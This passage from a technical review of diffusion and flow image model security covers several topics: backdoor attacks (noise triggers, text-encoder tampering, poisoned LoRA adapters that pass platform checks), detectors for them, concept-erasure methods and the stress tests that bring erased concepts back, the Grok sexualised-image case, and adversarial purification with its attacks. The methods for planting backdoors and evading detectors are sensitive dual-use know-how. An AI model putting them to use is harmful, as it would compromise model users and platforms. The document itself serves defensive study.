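Shan and colleagues proposed Nightshade as a way for artists to discourage unauthorised training. They argued that it would work even if developers detected the poisoned images, because developers would then leave them out of training. LightShed weakens this argument by making the images usable for training again.

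According to the University of Cambridge, people have downloaded Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool, almost nine million times in total. Many poisoned images are therefore probably online, but Shan and colleagues measured the damage only in models they had poisoned themselves.

### A trigger in the starting noise

One kind of backdoor alters the noising process that the model learns to reverse. Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, show that three known attacks follow the same general formula:

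x_t = a·x* + s·ε + c·r

Here x* is an image the attacker wants the model to generate, r is the trigger, and a and s are the usual weights on image and noise. The attacker chooses c, which is 0 before any noise is added and rises to 1 at step T. The BadDiffusion attack uses c = 1 − a, and the TrojDiff attack uses c = s. VillanDiffusion extends the idea to continuous time.

The attacker trains the network on these examples together with ordinary ones, which have c = 0 and normal images. At step T, ordinary noise is centred on zero and triggered noise on r. The network therefore learns two target distributions, and the starting noise determines which one it samples from. The triggered distribution can be a single picture or a whole category.

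Ordinary outputs stay normal because ordinary noise almost never looks like triggered noise. The network's best prediction weights the two kinds of example by their probability. If both kinds of example are equally common and their noise has the same variance, the natural logarithm of the odds that a starting noise x_T contains the trigger is

r·x_T − ‖r‖²/2

If the trigger adds 0.5 to each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, ‖r‖² is 768, and for ordinary noise the result averages −384 with a standard deviation of about 28. The attacker's examples therefore have practically no influence on ordinary generation. Even if the trigger covers only 100 of the 1,024 pixels, the average is −37.5, which corresponds to odds of less than one in ten quadrillion. At lower noise levels, the target image also helps to separate the two kinds of example.

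To use this backdoor, someone has to add the trigger to the starting noise. Users can't do this through a service that draws its own noise and accepts only prompts, but whoever runs the sampler still could.

### Recovering the trigger

A defender with the weights can search for a hidden trigger. In a backdoored model, the predicted noise for a triggered input is roughly ε + d·r, where the multiple d depends on the attack and the defender doesn't know it. Mo and colleagues remove d by comparing two inputs:

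1. Choose a candidate trigger r and add it to two noisy inputs made with different noises, ε₁ and ε₂.
2. Subtract the true noise from each prediction. For the correct trigger, both remainders equal d·r.
3. Adjust r to make the difference between the remainders small, with a penalty that keeps r from shrinking to zero.

The defender does not know the target image either, but close to step T the image hardly affects the input, so the first round of the search can use random noise instead. Later rounds use the image that the candidate trigger generates. In a clean model, the search ends near r = 0, so a result far from zero reveals a backdoor. The defender can also use the recovered trigger to check each starting noise before generation.

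Mo and colleagues tested the method on 100 clean and 120 backdoored CIFAR-10 models and classified all of them correctly. They also made no errors on two collections of celebrity faces. The search took 11 to 25 minutes on one graphics card, while training each model had taken more than a day. Elijah, an earlier method that assumes a fixed value for d, identified only 52% of the BadDiffusion models in one version of the test. It also labelled every clean model in the TrojDiff test as backdoored.

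Very faint triggers are harder to recover. When the researchers reduced the trigger to a tenth of its strength, detection of TrojDiff became less reliable, but the model's ordinary images also got much worse. The odds formula explains why. If the trigger adds only 0.05 to each number, even an ideal test would mistake about 8% of ordinary noises for triggered ones, so a network can't fully separate the two distributions.

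Attackers can also avoid detection without using a faint trigger. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that Mo and colleagues' method performs poorly on some difficult combinations of trigger and target, and that an attacker can get past the detector with a trigger designed to resemble normal noise. A strong trigger might also resemble normal noise, and poor image quality would then not necessarily reveal it. The perfect detection rates therefore apply to the triggers that Mo and colleagues tested.

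### Tampering with the text encoder

In a text-to-image model, the trigger can be a word or a single character. The Rickrolling attack, published in 2023, retrains only the text encoder. When the trigger appears in a prompt, the encoder returns vectors close to those for a description chosen by the attacker, so the denoising network generates an image matching that description.

*When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) found that training a backdoor into a model also damages the output for some prompts that do not contain the trigger. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a backdoor that turns images black and white produced a colour picture when given the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat" without the trigger. The backdoor training had distorted the text encoder's representation of the target style and of similar descriptions.

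They measured the drift in a prompt's meaning as

drift = 1 − cos(f_clean, f_tampered)

where f_clean and f_tampered are the vectors that the original and altered encoders return for the same prompt. They compared 120 prompts related to the target with 120 unrelated ones. The average drift was 9.43 times as large for related prompts when the target was black and white, 3.17 times when it was blur, and 1.50 times when it was a dog. Ordinary quality tests can miss this because few of their prompts are close to the target. Earlier work had reported only a small fall in the average match between image and prompt, from about 0.30 to 0.28, but for some black-and-white prompts Chen and Zhu found a fall of 0.10.

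The drift score could help an auditor who has a clean copy of the same encoder, but Chen and Zhu don't turn it into a detector with a measured error rate. A low score would not rule out a backdoor. For the dog backdoor, the average match between image and prompt was not significantly worse for related prompts than for unrelated ones. Another attack, which adds a new word without changing the encoder's other weights, also did little damage to the results of ordinary prompts.

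Chen and Zhu also argue that disabling the trigger would leave the drift in place, because that repair does not change how the encoder treats related prompts. Replacing the encoder with a verified original would remove both problems.

### Tampering with the denoising network

Other attacks change how the denoising network responds to a prompt. BadT2I trains the network on altered pairs of images and text. EvilEdit edits a few attention weights directly, without training data, so that, for example, the prompt "beautiful dog" produces a zebra. A third method hides the backdoor in the type of fine-tuning used to teach a model a personal subject from a few pictures.

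Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, detect these attacks from the predicted noise. In normal generation, the prediction changes little from one step to the next. A trigger makes the sampler leave its usual path, which causes a jump at some steps. The detector therefore calculates the mean squared difference between consecutive predictions and flags a prompt if this exceeds

μ_t + k_t·σ_t

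at any monitored step. μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation for 500 clean prompts. The multiplier k_t ranges from 2.5, at the steps where clean prompts vary most, to 6, where they vary least.

The auditor needs logs of the predicted noise, which is a form of grey-box access, but does not need to know the trigger. The table shows how accurately the method separated clean from triggered prompts, where 50% is chance. NaviT2I, an earlier detector, needs white-box access because it examines the activity of individual neurons.

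| Attack | NaviT2I, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Noise consistency, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Noise consistency, SDXL | Noise consistency, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-word trigger | 91.4% | 93.8% | 92.2% | 76.7% |
| BadT2I, longer trigger | 74.5% | 91.2% | 87.5% | 85.4% |
| VillanDiffusion | 93.9% | 96.2% | Not reported | Not reported |
| EvilEdit | 63.4% | 74.4% | 66.4% | Not reported |
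| Personalised backdoor | 52.7% | 74.9% | 67.7% | Not reported |

The detector's average accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is 86.1%. If the errors fell equally on clean and triggered prompts, it would flag about 14% of ordinary requests, which is too many for automatic blocking. It could still help an auditor choose which prompts to examine. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a flow model, Wang and colleagues compared consecutive noisy samples instead of noise predictions. NaviT2I was close to chance on that model.

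The detector's accuracy also fell sharply when users chose a different guidance strength from the one used for the clean prompts, so an auditor needs a separate baseline for each strength. Attackers who know about the method can train the backdoor to keep the predictions consistent. In tests, this made detection harder but clearly reduced image quality.

Once a backdoor is detected, the model's owner can try to remove it. Wei and colleagues' survey divides removal methods into general ones, such as further fine-tuning or adding noise, and those that first recover the trigger. Wang and colleagues repair the model without needing to identify the trigger. They start from one flagged prompt, use a language model to write 100 variations, and fine-tune the network mainly at the noise levels where the anomaly appeared. A second image generator supplies examples of what the prompts should produce.

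Across four attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, this repair reduced the average success rate from 84.9% to 1.5% in about three minutes per model, with almost no change in FID on clean prompts. Fine-tuning at all noise levels for the same number of steps left it at 29.7%. However, the tests used the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the second generator, and an owner who had that could go back to it instead, unless they wanted to keep their own later fine-tuning. The repair also can't begin until someone has found a prompt that activates the backdoor.

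### Add-on files and public repositories

LoRA adapters are an easier way to spread tampered weights, because people download these small files from strangers and often merge several into a new one. *Customization under Fire* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that users of the sharing site Civitai train about 868,000 adapters a month.

In one study, LoRA adapters kept their advertised art style but also had a hidden function. Some added a brand's logo or a phishing link whenever a prompt contained an ordinary word, such as "sportswear". Anyone might type such a word by chance, so the effect is close to poisoning. Others produced forbidden images in response to a secret phrase, which is a conventional backdoor. Earlier attacks, when adapted to LoRA, had succeeded less than 8% of the time.

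Chen and colleagues uploaded adapters with logos and phishing links to Civitai and a Chinese site, Liblib, and neither site flagged them. On Civitai, the hidden function worked in 85% to 100% of test images, depending on the adapter. It still worked every time after five successive merges with clean adapters in equal proportions. In a separate test, giving the clean adapter one and a half times the weight of the poisoned one reduced the phishing link's success rate to 29%. The rate rose to 75% when the prompt also named the poisoned adapter's style.

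PEFTGuard, a detector that reads an adapter's weights, was up to 84% accurate when its training examples had the same hidden target as the test files. With unfamiliar targets, its accuracy was between 62% and 78%, apart from one version that did no better than chance in either test. The other versions caught all 50 poisoned files in each test, although Chen and colleagues conclude that attackers could probably evade the detector with a new target. Every error these versions made was a false alarm. The best one wrongly flagged 16 of 50 clean files in the familiar-target test and 22 of 50 in the unfamiliar-target test. At the lower rate, a site that received 868,000 clean adapters a month would have to review about 278,000 of them.

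The uploads show that tampered files could pass the two sites' checks at the time, but they aren't evidence that criminals are using such files. Chen and colleagues kept the poisoned adapters private, deleted them after the tests, and tested the forbidden-image adapters only in the laboratory. They also report that harmless-looking variants of popular adapters gained over 100 downloads in a day. These variants were presumably clean, since the poisoned adapters were never public. Both sites acknowledged the researchers' warnings but announced no specific countermeasures.

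Mo, Wang, Chen and their colleagues all tested backdoors made by researchers, and none reports finding a malicious one in a public repository. This is only weak evidence that such files are rare, because Chen and colleagues found that the sites checked preview images and checked for reposted files but did not inspect the weights for hidden functions.

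## How well do safeguards stop a model from generating forbidden content?

Developers can add safeguards against forbidden images at five points, from the choice of training data to a check on the finished picture. Three of these safeguards are separate programs or sampling rules, so anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave them out. The other two, training-data filtering and concept erasure, change the model's weights, but in tests, models could still generate some forbidden content after either one.

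### Where each safeguard acts

| Safeguard | When it acts | Does it survive when the weights are public? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Before training | Yes, but later training can add the content |
| Prompt check | Before generation | No |
| Steering during sampling | At each denoising step | No |
| Concept erasure in the weights | After training | Partly, because later changes can undo it |
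| Check on the finished image | After generation | No |

Filtering the training data takes a lot of computing time, because a developer who discovers another problem after training has to filter and train again. Stable Diffusion 2.0, an attempt to train on web images without explicit pictures, took 150,000 hours of graphics-card time. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, ran it on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A detector found exposed body parts in 417 of the results, compared with 796 for version 1.4. The two versions also have different text encoders, so filtering may not explain the whole drop.

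Prompt checks and image checks require far fewer resources, and they catch different problems. Only an image check can catch an explicit picture generated from a harmless prompt. The first Stable Diffusion release came with an image check, but users could easily disable it.

Steering changes the sampler's predictions or the vectors that represent the prompt. SAFREE, for example, looks for toxic concepts among the prompt's vectors and removes the part of those vectors that points towards them (*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, 2026). According to *Obliviate* (2026), erasing a concept from the model's weights is significantly harder to get around than steering.

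### Training a model to move away from a concept

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues call their method Erased Stable Diffusion. It needs only the name of the concept c. The aim is to make images less probable the more clearly they show c:

p_new(x) ∝ p(x) / p(c | x)^η

The number η sets the strength. Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

∇log p_new(x) = ∇log p(x) − η·∇log p(c | x)

By Bayes' rule, the last gradient equals ∇log p(x | c) − ∇log p(x). Scores are predicted noise multiplied by −1/s, so the same equation holds for the noise predictions:

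ε_target = ε̂(no prompt) − η·[ε̂(c) − ε̂(no prompt)]

This is the guidance formula with w = −η, so the target extrapolates away from the concept. Like guidance, it is a heuristic, because the derivation doesn't hold exactly for noisy images.

Training takes four steps:

1. Generate a partly denoised image x_t with the model being edited, using c as the prompt.
2. Run a frozen copy of the original model on x_t twice, with and without the prompt c.
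3. Combine the two predictions into ε_target.
4. Adjust the edited model so that its own prediction for c moves closer to ε_target.

Erasing +1 in the earlier example with data points −1 and +1 shows how erasure can overshoot. At the start of generation, the denoised estimate is 0 without a prompt and 1 with the prompt "+1". With η = 1, the edited model learns to return 0 − (1 − 0) = −1, the other data point. But once the sample is close to −1, the formula gives −1 − (1 − (−1)) = −3, well outside the data. Guidance during sampling further multiplies the push away from the concept by w. This overshoot may be one reason strong erasure damages images.

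The effect also depends on which layers are changed. Cross-attention layers bring the prompt into the network, and changing only these layers erased Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him, with little effect on other styles. Changing the other layers weakened a concept whether or not the prompt named it, which is useful for removing nudity because it can appear without being mentioned in the prompt. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) describes the training loss as a central building block of later erasure methods.

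### Editing the layers that read the prompt

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replace training with a single calculation that takes less than a minute. In each cross-attention layer, two matrices convert the text vectors into keys, which determine where in the picture a word has an effect, and values, which determine what it contributes. Let W_old be one of these matrices. To erase a concept with text vector cᵢ, the method chooses a replacement cᵢ*, such as "art" for an artist's name, and finds the matrix W that minimises

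Σ_erase ‖W·cᵢ − W_old·cᵢ*‖² + Σ_keep ‖W·cⱼ − W_old·cⱼ‖²

The first sum makes each erased name act like its replacement, and the second keeps the listed concepts as they were. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution directly:

W = (Σ_erase W_old·cᵢ*·cᵢᵀ + Σ_keep W_old·cⱼ·cⱼᵀ) · (Σ_erase cᵢ·cᵢᵀ + Σ_keep cⱼ·cⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The researchers tested how many artists they could erase from a list of 1,000 while keeping the rest. After 100 erasures, the FID on ordinary captions was 15.09, close to the original 14.49. After 500, it had worsened to 72.40. Text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have only 768 entries, so in general no matrix can meet the requirements for all 1,000 artists exactly. The errors probably grow as more of the artists have to be erased rather than kept.

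Erasing a concept can also weaken concepts on neither list. Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, give the example of an edit to erase "garbage truck" that also suppresses "tow truck". They propose finding the directions that the erased concept shares with concepts worth keeping, and leaving those directions unchanged.

### What changes in flow transformers

The velocity is a linear function of the predicted noise for a given noisy sample, so the Erased Stable Diffusion target keeps its form:

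v_target = v(no prompt) − η·[v(c) − v(no prompt)]

The architecture is a bigger obstacle than the switch to velocities. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EraseAnything++* that FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers to edit, because its attention works on text and image vectors together. FLUX also relies on the text encoder T5, which represents sentences better than single words. In one test, the words closest to "nude" in T5's vocabulary were "lean", "deer" and "girl". Word similarity would therefore be a poor way to choose what else to erase or protect.

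EraseAnything++ trains a LoRA adapter on the velocity target and penalises attention to the concept's words. A second loss keeps the predictions for other concepts unchanged. When the two losses conflict, the method limits the damage. If g_e and g_p are the gradients of the erasure loss and the preservation loss, the update direction is

d = g_e + m·g_p, where m = max(0, −(g_p·g_e + k)/‖g_p‖²)

The tolerance k sets how much harm one update may do to other concepts. If g_p·g_e = −5, ‖g_p‖² = 4 and k = 1, then m = 1 and g_p·d = −1, which is the limit set by k. To save computation, the practical version estimates m from changes in the preservation loss.

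On FLUX, images generated from the same 4,703 prompts contained 605 detected body parts before erasure and 182 afterwards. FID hardly changed, rising from 21.32 to 21.67. Unified Concept Editing left slightly fewer detections, 173, but raised the FID to 30.71. The count is a crude measure of explicit content, since armpits, bellies and feet made up 377 of the original 605 detections.

Video is harder to safeguard because a concept missing from the first frames can return later. When Fan and colleagues applied erasure only to the first frame in tests on the video generator Open-Sora, nudity reappeared in 23.6% of initially clean clips. Applying it to all frames lowered this to 7.2%. A rival method, VideoEraser, suppressed nudity partly by reducing movement, with the share of clips showing real motion falling from 57.6% to 19.4%.

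Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Vector Erasure*, leave the weights of FLUX alone and correct the velocity during sampling. They choose a harmless anchor for each concept, such as "a painting" for "a painting by Picasso", and calculate

Δ = v(anchor) − v(concept)

q = v(user's prompt)·Δ/‖Δ‖

A strongly negative q means that the sample is moving towards the forbidden concept and away from the anchor. If q is below a threshold τ, the sampler uses

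v_new = v(user's prompt) + γ(τ − q)·Δ/‖Δ‖

and otherwise it leaves the velocity unchanged. With τ = −15 and γ = 3, the settings in the main tests, a q of −10 causes no correction. A q of −20 causes a correction of 15, which raises q to −5.

Raising the threshold τ erases more forbidden content but lowers image quality. At τ = 0, the count of exposed body parts fell from 605 to 52, with an FID of 23.66. At τ = −15, it fell to 146, with a better FID of 21.70. A version that applied a correction to every prompt reduced the count to 22, but its FID was worse, at 41.54.

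Each step needs three network evaluations instead of one, which raised the time per image from 5.5 to 16.4 seconds. Correcting only the first 8 of 28 steps cut the time to 8.6 seconds and left 212 detections, so most of the benefit comes from the early steps. Like other steering methods, this one offers no protection once someone else runs the weights.

### How much do erasure methods remove, and what else goes with it?

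Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the widest comparison here, in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*. Their method, CeFlune, records how each linear layer responds during generation, first with a prompt for the concept and then with an empty prompt. It retrains only the layers whose two series of responses are not clearly correlated. To erase parachutes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, it retrained six layers, which contain about 1% of the parameters.

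Six concepts were erased, one at a time: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a fish). The erasure rate is the share of images in which a detector did not find the concept. Text-image agreement measures how well images match 200 ordinary captions.

| Method | Erasure rate, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Agreement | Erasure rate, Stable Diffusion 3 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
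| None | 14.17% | 25.75 | 31.42% | 25.37 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 68.67% | 25.65 | 35.08% | 25.36 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 86.00% | 24.99 | 95.83% | 21.36 |
| SalUn (retrains selected weights) | 86.67% | 25.50 | 92.75% | 25.82 |
| STEREO (trains against recovery attempts) | 96.33% | 24.74 | Not tested | Not tested |
| CeFlune | 96.83% | 24.57 | 96.83% | 24.83 |
| SAeUron (suppresses internal features) | 100.00% | 14.07 | Not tested | Not tested |

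The rates without erasure are above zero because the models sometimes fail to draw the concept and the detectors sometimes miss it. The erasure rate means little by itself, because a model that returned random noise would also score 100%. SAeUron had a perfect score, but after it removed Van Gogh's style, the detector found none of five unrelated objects, such as apples and bicycles, in any image. This extreme result might partly reflect how Li and colleagues set SAeUron up.

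CeFlune's agreement on Stable Diffusion 1.4 also varied between concepts. Erasing parachutes lowered it to 19.58, while the average for the other five concepts was 25.57, almost the same as before. CeFlune's lead over STEREO in the erasure rate is about six images in 1,200, too small to show that either is better.

The results for Stable Diffusion 3 support Fan and colleagues' warning about older methods. Unified Concept Editing had little effect, and Erased Stable Diffusion removed the concepts but damaged ordinary images. But SalUn transferred well. EraseAnything++ reached only 62.58%, perhaps because its designers built and tuned it for FLUX.

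When a concept is erased from a model, closely related concepts are harder to preserve than unrelated ones. After CeFlune removed Van Gogh's style, the detector missed another painter's style in 22.8% of the images where it was requested, up from 6.2%. For unrelated objects, the miss rate rose from 0.7% to 3.0%. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) consider this problem unsolved in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* and give the example of preserving Will Smith while erasing Barack Obama.

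Erasure also works less well when several concepts are erased together. With five erased at once, CeFlune's average erasure rate was 83.9%. Its rate for nudity was 65.0%, compared with 94.0% when nudity was the only concept erased. A public model would probably need many more than five concepts erased.

### Is the concept removed or only harder to reach?

Researchers have recovered erased concepts from both diffusion and flow models. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways erasure could work. It may stop the concept's name from guiding the model towards the concept, while leaving the model able to draw it, or it may make the model unlikely to draw the concept at all.

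The tests covered ten objects and three art styles on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The stress-test column gives the worse result from two automated searches for inputs that bring the removed concept back.

| Method | Concept found, ordinary prompt | Concept found, stress test | Unrelated concepts drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Concept Editing | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion, cross-attention layers | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
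| Erased Stable Diffusion, other layers | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Training to denoise the concept badly | 0.6% | 6.5% | 52.2% |

All five methods appear to work with ordinary prompts, but the stress tests show that the first two mostly break the link between the name and the picture. The last two resist these tests much better, but they also make the model lose many unrelated concepts. Even STEREO looked less thorough in a different kind of test, where the concept returned in 21.2% of images.

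Li and colleagues ran five stress tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4. On average, the erased concept returned in 23.7% of attempts against CeFlune and 28.1% against STEREO. Averaging strong and weak tests understates the risk, because an attacker would use whichever works best. Li and colleagues define resistance by the worst case, in which the concept returned in 45.0% of attempts against CeFlune, 59.6% against STEREO and 94.2% against Erased Stable Diffusion.

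The evidence on flow models is similar. Fan and colleagues ran four tests of their method, EraseAnything++, on FLUX, and in the hardest the erased concept returned in 86.2% of attempts. They write that their method had the lowest rate in every test, but their table shows this for only one of the four. Zhang and colleagues report that Differential Vector Erasure did better, cutting the average success rate across six collections of adversarial prompts from 72.5% to 10.8%. But these collections already existed, and prompts designed against this defence might succeed more often.

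A successful stress test doesn't always prove that the weights kept the concept, because some tests supply information about the missing picture. When Li and colleagues removed this information from one test, its success rate against Erased Stable Diffusion fell from 95.4% to 60.8%. The remaining successes are harder to explain unless the model kept some knowledge of the concept.

Later training can also bring a concept back. After a short training run on pictures in Van Gogh's style, CeFlune's erasure rate for that style fell from 99% to zero, while another method, AdvUnlearn, kept a rate of 72.5%. A model that had never learned the style might pick it up quickly too, so the experiment needed such a model for comparison. Whether the erased model still held the style or learned it anew, anyone releasing its weights faces the same practical problem, because others can train it to produce the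 style.

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues wrote in 2023 that users could not circumvent their erasure method even with access to the model's weights. Later tests showed that they could. Erasure still makes a model much less likely to produce forbidden content by accident or in response to an ordinary request for it, which is useful in a service that also checks prompts and images.

### The Grok case

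In January 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images on the social network X. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, citing reports of undressed images of people and sexualised images of children. On 26 January, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform.

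X first let only paying subscribers generate images through Grok's account on the network. On 14 January it announced that the account would no longer let any user edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It also said it would block users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal.

The timing suggests policy was the main cause. xAI introduced restrictions within weeks and varied them by country, so it could have had at least partial ones from the start. It had also offered a "spicy" setting for sexual content in its image and video generator since August 2025. There was also a technical failure. Reuters reported in February that Grok still sometimes produced sexualised images of people despite the new restrictions.

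The case provides little evidence about diffusion in particular, because xAI described Aurora, the image model it introduced in December 2024, as autoregressive, meaning it generates a picture piece by piece. Concept erasure would not have been enough in any type of model, because a swimsuit is an ordinary subject and the harm came from adding one to a real person's photograph without consent. Editing the weights cannot establish consent, so a service has to address consent when a user uploads the photograph and makes the request.

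## What does adding noise to an existing image and denoising it remove?

Adding some noise to an image and then denoising it removes small changes and keeps the large structure. This procedure, called purification, runs the forward process only to a moderate noise level, then runs the sampler back to a clean image. Defenders use it to remove alterations meant to fool a classifier, and imitators can use it to remove alterations that artists make to protect their style.

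### How much noise hides a change

Take an image x and an altered version x + δ. After noising, the first follows a Gaussian distribution centred on a·x and the second follows one centred on a·(x + δ), both with variance s² per number. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how different two distributions are, as the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they give to samples from one of them. For these two Gaussians it is

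D = a²‖δ‖²/(2s²)

With a = 0.8, s = 0.6 and ‖δ‖ = 0.5, D is 0.64 × 0.25/0.72, or about 0.22. Someone given both images and a noised copy of one could identify the original at most 63% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Later processing cannot increase the divergence, so a denoiser that sees only the noised copy can't make the two originals easier to tell apart.

Large differences survive the same noise. Two unrelated CIFAR-10 images might differ by a root-mean-square of 0.5 across their 3,072 numbers. Then ‖δ‖ is about 27.7 and D is 683, so there is no doubt which of the two images the noisy one came from.

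Adding more noise hides larger changes to the image, but also genuine details of the same size. The denoiser replaces whatever the noise has hidden, whether an attacker's pattern or the texture of a dog's fur, with something plausible.

### Cleaning images for a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, the usual test lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. A defence's robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

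In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to purify attacked images. They proved that the divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images falls steadily as noise is added. They also derived an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean original. This limit rises with the noise, so an intermediate noise level works best.

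DiffPure adds noise to an image and denoises it before classification. On CIFAR-10, with noise equivalent to step 100 of 1,000, robust accuracy was 70.64%, compared with 65.24% for the best classifier of the same design trained on adversarial examples without extra data. On ImageNet, a standard classifier with DiffPure reached 40.93% against changes of up to 4/255. DiffPure does not require retraining the classifier or knowing the attack. Classifiers trained against one kind of attack often failed against another, in one case with a robust accuracy of 0.1%.

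The right amount of noise depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, adding noise up to step 100 instead of step 75 raised robust accuracy from 77.4% to 81.4% in one of the weaker tests, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.0% to 89.0%. Far more noise could be added when the task was to tell whether a person in a portrait wears glasses. At step 500, where noise makes up about 92% of the variance on Ho and colleagues' schedule, accuracy on unaltered portraits was still 93.8%.

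The divergence formula gives a reason to doubt the CIFAR-10 result. In later measurements, a typical attack at this strength had a length of about 1.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 2.15 on the model's scale from −1 to 1. At step 100, a is 0.947 and s is 0.321, so D is about 20, and an ideal observer could tell the two noised images apart 99.9% of the time. Reducing D to 0.22 would take about 490 steps, by which point little of a 32 × 32 picture is left. Since the noise has not erased the change by step 100, DiffPure works to the extent that the network removes the change along with the noise, and an attacker may be able to design a change that the network keeps.

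### Stronger attacks on DiffPure

To find such a change, an attacker with the weights needs the gradient of the whole defence, including every denoising step. Computing it takes a lot of memory, and *DiffAttack* (2023) notes that gradients can also vanish or explode. Some early tests therefore used a shortcut that treats the purifier as leaving the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this shortcut works against simple filters but poorly against diffusion, because diffusion considerably alters even clean images.

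Nie and colleagues computed full gradients by solving a second equation numerically. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) found that errors in the numerical solution had made Nie's attack too weak. When they calculated the gradient directly, using a purifier with fewer steps where memory ran out, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 46.84%. The accuracy of a variant that guides the purified image towards the input fell from 75.59% to 24.06%. A separate evaluation in *ADBM* (2024) put DiffPure at 45.83%.

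Much of the remaining robustness comes from randomness. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) fixed the purifier's random draws and let the attacker know them. Robust accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet. An attacker who doesn't know the draws has to tailor the change to one set, and the purifier then uses a different one. The best changes for two different sets had an average correlation of only 0.08, and averaging the gradient over many draws raised the match with the best change to only 0.17.

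An attacker usually can't know the random numbers drawn on someone else's server, but may be able to submit the same picture repeatedly. *FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) allowed ten attempts with DiffHammer, an attack that concentrates on the random paths where purification is weakest. The table shows how DiffPure did on CIFAR-10 under these tests, except in the last row, which is for a close equivalent.

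| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shortcut that ignores the purifier's effect | 81.5% |
| Original test, gradient from a second equation | 70.6% |
| Gradient calculated directly | 46.8% |
| DiffHammer, average over ten attempts | 40.6% |
| DiffHammer, correct in all ten attempts | 17.7% |
| Random draws known to the attacker | 23.7% |

Some of the failures in the ten-attempt figure come from the randomness of purification, which also causes mistakes on unaltered images. DiffPure labelled only 73.7% of unaltered images correctly in all ten attempts, although its average accuracy on them was 90.0%. The attack still causes most of the failures on attacked images.

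### What purification does to the image

Nie and colleagues described the purified images as matching the clean ones. Purified images can look clean, but Liu and Wei found that on CIFAR-10 they were further from the clean originals than the attacked images were. Purification increased the average distance from 1.08 to 3.64 and reduced SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, from 0.965 to 0.796.

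The protection comes from compressing the differences between images. With the random draws fixed, images within a distance of about 1.00 of a common centre ended up within about 0.24 of a new centre. An attacker's change shrinks in the same way, so it is less likely to push the image across the classifier's decision boundary. At step 20, distances shrank to 42% of their original size and robust accuracy with known draws was 1.0%. By step 150, they shrank to 20% and robust accuracy was 35.3%. When the draws varied, the outputs spread out to a distance of 3.28, so the particular noise affects the result far more than the attacker's change does.

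*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* likewise finds that purification mostly smooths or redirects the effect of a change and rarely restores the original response.

### Purification with flow models

Collaert and colleagues built two purifiers with flow matching. The deterministic one learns straight lines from attacked images to their clean originals, so it starts from the attacked image and adds no noise. The random one uses an ordinary flow model, which generates images from Gaussian noise. It first mixes the attacked image with noise to a data share of λ = 0.85. It then adds fresh noise before each step forward, which lowers λ to 0.775 at the first step. DiffPure's step 100 corresponds to about λ = 0.75, so DiffPure and the random purifier use similar amounts of noise.

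| Purifier, CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | Attacker unaware of the purifier | DiffHammer, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.0% | 89.1% | 40.6% |
| Random flow | 89.6% | 88.8% | 43.1% |
| Deterministic flow | 96.0% | 92.2% | 1.2% |

The deterministic flow is the best choice against an attacker who does not know about it, provided the attack resembles the ones in its training data. It gives almost no protection against an attacker who has its weights. The random flow's lead over DiffPure is small given that each figure varied by about 1.4 points between runs. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, both scored about 16%. Collaert and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested is practical against an attacker with full access.

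*FMVP* (2026) extends the deterministic approach to video. It replaces random parts of an attacked clip with noise and trains a flow model to turn the result into the clean clip.

### Certified smoothing

Every figure so far depends on the attacks that someone thought to try. Certified smoothing instead proves that no change below a stated length can alter the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classify each copy and return the most common label. If the top label has probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂, the answer stays the same for every change shorter than

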